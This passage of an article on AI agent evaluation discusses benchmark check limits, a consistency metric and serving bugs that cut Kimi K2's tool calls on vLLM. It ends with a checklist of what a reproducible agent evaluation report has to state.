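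Comparing databases also has limits. For 477 of the 507 workflows, the check doesn't cover what the agent tells the customer, so a run passes even if the agent makes the right change and then describes it wrongly. An agent in τ-bench can also pass after returning an item without the confirmation the policy requires. Li and colleagues left out workflows with more than one defensible result, which are presumably common in real offices.

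On average across models, they attribute 80% of failures to tool errors or failed lookups from which the agent did not recover. This figure needs some caution because their labelling rule checks for this category first. If the agent does not recover from a failed lookup and also issues an unrelated wrong refund, the run gets the tool label.

### Whether consistency has kept up with accuracy

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, compared 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, which involves web browsing and work with files, and the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench without known errors. Each task ran five times, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it. The measure of consistency for one task is:

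```text
consistency = (2 × share of successful runs − 1)²
```

Five successes out of five give a score of 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give a score of 1, because the agent behaved the same way each time.

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but consistency stayed low even in recent models. An overall reliability score, which also covers robustness and how well a model predicts its own success, improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents tended to take similar kinds of action in each run, but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

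The formula partly explains this pattern. A weak model that always fails a task gets the highest consistency score, while a better model that solves it three times out of five scores close to zero. As models improve, they will go through a stage where they solve many tasks only some of the time, so the score can stay flat or fall while the agent becomes more useful. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that low accuracy explains why some models are more consistent on GAIA's harder tasks.

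The last OpenAI and Anthropic models in that comparison were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and results from newer models are more encouraging. On ThinkingBox-Bench, GPT-5.2 solved 44 workflows in all 20 attempts and GPT-6 Astra solved 231, although the average rose only from 46% to 58%. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 70 in all 20 attempts and Opus 5 solved 241. Workflows that an agent always fails don't add to these counts. Progress has not been steady, since GPT-5.6 Sol had a lower count than the older GPT-5.4, and these results come from a single benchmark with a single harness. Still, consistency no longer seems to have stalled.

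### Kimi K2 on two servers

Repeated runs on one service can't reveal a fault in the service itself. Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is an unusually clear example. Anyone can download and run its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and Moonshot AI has published a set of test requests for comparing other services with its own.

On Moonshot AI's service, 4,000 requests led to 1,286 tool calls, all of which fit their schemas. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports that when an engineer sent the same requests to the same model on vLLM, a popular program for running models, only 218 calls succeeded, about 17% of the official number. Another 30 violated their schemas. The engineer found three faults in the surrounding software, although most of the missing calls looked like poor judgment by the model, which had not tried to call a tool at all.

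The worst fault was a missing marker at the end of the prompt. Kimi's chat template adds a marker that opens the assistant's turn, but only if the serving program passes a particular setting. For security reasons, vLLM passed only settings that the template code declared by name, and the code did not declare this one. The prompt therefore stopped after the user's message, and the model continued the conversation in plain text instead of answering. The engineer found the fault by building the prompts by hand and sending them to the model directly, which removed most of the failures.

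Another fault affected conversations that already contained a tool call. The text next to such a call is often empty. vLLM converted the empty text into a list, and the template, which expected plain text, printed the list into the prompt:

```text
[{'type': 'text', 'text': ''}]
```

The model then had to continue a conversation with a stray piece of program code in the middle.

The last fault was in the parser. Kimi labels each call with a name such as `functions.search:2`, and vLLM extracted the tool's name with code equivalent to this:

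```python
function_id.split('.')[1].split(':')[0]
```

The code splits the label at the dot, takes the second piece and removes the number, which leaves `search`. Sometimes the model wrote only `search:2`. Without a dot, the code raised an error and vLLM discarded an otherwise valid call. According to the Kimi team, the model tends to copy such labels from earlier calls in the history that came from other systems. Moonshot AI's service renames all old labels before passing them to the model, so its users avoid the problem.

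Moonshot AI corrected the template, and the engineer proposed changes to vLLM. The results table for the next test lists 1,007 successful calls and 318 schema errors. (The text below the table gives 971 and 316, without explaining the difference.) According to the post, these changes brought vLLM much closer to the official service's performance, but the table shows that 24% of the calls still violated their schemas, compared with none on Moonshot AI's service. The table also lists an "overall success rate" of 99.925%, but this is only the share of requests that finished (3,997 of 4,000).

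Some of the remaining errors were calls to tools that were not available in the current request, such as an image generator that had appeared earlier in the conversation. Moonshot AI's service prevents these calls with a constrained decoding component it calls the "Enforcer", which vLLM lacked. The official score of zero schema errors therefore depends on the model together with the Enforcer and the renaming step, neither of which comes with the downloaded weights.

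The post does not separate the effects of the individual fixes, and each total comes from one run. But chance alone cannot plausibly explain a drop from 1,286 calls to 218.

### Comparing vendors

Many companies sell access to open models, and customers tend to compare these vendors by price and speed. Moonshot AI's K2 Vendor Verifier compares their tool calls. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, a program replays stored conversations on a vendor's service and records whether the model calls a tool. It compares these decisions with those of the official service, using a score (F1) that falls when the vendor's model makes extra calls or misses expected ones. As a rough guide, a score of 0.73 or higher is acceptable. The program also checks whether each call matches the tool's schema.

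The threshold is presumably this low because the model runs at temperature 1, so even the official service's results would sometimes differ between runs. Meeting the threshold doesn't guarantee a good service, since the repaired vLLM setup scored 0.84 on this measure while a quarter of its calls were malformed.

The schema check can also miss problems, because an agent can fail by omitting a needed call even when every call it makes is valid. In a comparison dated 15 November 2025 for a newer model, K2 Thinking, Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* lists 1,958 calls on the official service and 1,703 on Fireworks, another vendor. Fireworks' model made 13% fewer calls, although every call on both services was valid.

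Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) cites a test by Andon Labs that also found better tool calling on the official service. Moonshot AI sells that service, so it has an interest in this result. The company's own test also treats the official service's decisions as correct, so a vendor whose model made better decisions would lose points.

In 2026 Moonshot AI replaced the test with a broader one. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that wrong decoding settings had caused a significant share of the odd scores users complained about. The official service now enforces the correct temperature when the model reasons before it answers. The new test first checks that a vendor applies such settings, then runs five benchmarks. One is a long mathematics test meant to expose errors that short tests miss, such as those caused by storing the weights at lower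 precision. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each. Vendors can afford this, but most customers can't and so depend on published results.

### What a reproducible report has to state

Each of these cases involves something a reader must know before trying to repeat a result. The entries for Ana's agent in the table below are invented.

| Item | Ana's entry | Why a reader needs it |
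|---|---|---|
| Model version | Exact release of the weights, stored at 8 bits per number | A newer or more compressed copy may behave differently |
| Provider and serving program | Her own computer, vLLM 0.11.0 | Kimi K2 made 1,286 valid calls on one service and 218 on another |
| Chat template | The file supplied with the weights, with a fixed date | A missing marker stopped most of Kimi K2's calls |
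| Decoding settings | Temperature 0.6, at most 4,096 tokens per reply | Temperature alone changed DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points |
| Harness | Version, tools, starting folder, ten steps, full history kept | Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of issues in one harness and 34.9% in another |
| Prompts | Full text of both wordings and all tool descriptions | Rewording can reverse the order of two models |
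| Tasks and outside tools | One edit on a fresh copy of the project, no web access | Benchmarks receive corrections, and websites change |
| Runs | 20 per wording, with 13 and 17 successes, none left out | The best of several runs looks better than the agent is |
| Repairs and retries | Six added braces, one retry allowed after malformed output | Both can hide the model's own error rate |

The last row is easy to overlook. Retries can hide formatting mistakes just as repairs do. If 90% of a model's calls are valid and attempts are independent, one silent retry raises the rate to 99% (1 − 0.1²), the same rate as a model that makes a tenth as many mistakes and never retries. A report should therefore give the rate before and after repairs and retries, and state what happened to runs that ended in a server error. Li and colleagues, for instance, repeat a request up to five times after certain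 temporary server errors and count any run that still breaks as a failure.

Correct settings don't always reach the model, as vLLM's missing marker shows. The most reliable record is the exact sequence of tokens the model received in at least one run, together with its raw output. With open weights, another developer can compare that sequence with their own and find the first difference. Companies that sell access to closed models usually don't reveal the sequence, so the developer can save only the request, the reply and the date.

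Even with this much detail, Ana would not know whether her new wording helped. If the wording made no difference, she would see a gap at least as large as 13 versus 17 successes about 27% of the time. If the true success rates were 65% and 85%, she would need about 70 runs per wording for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
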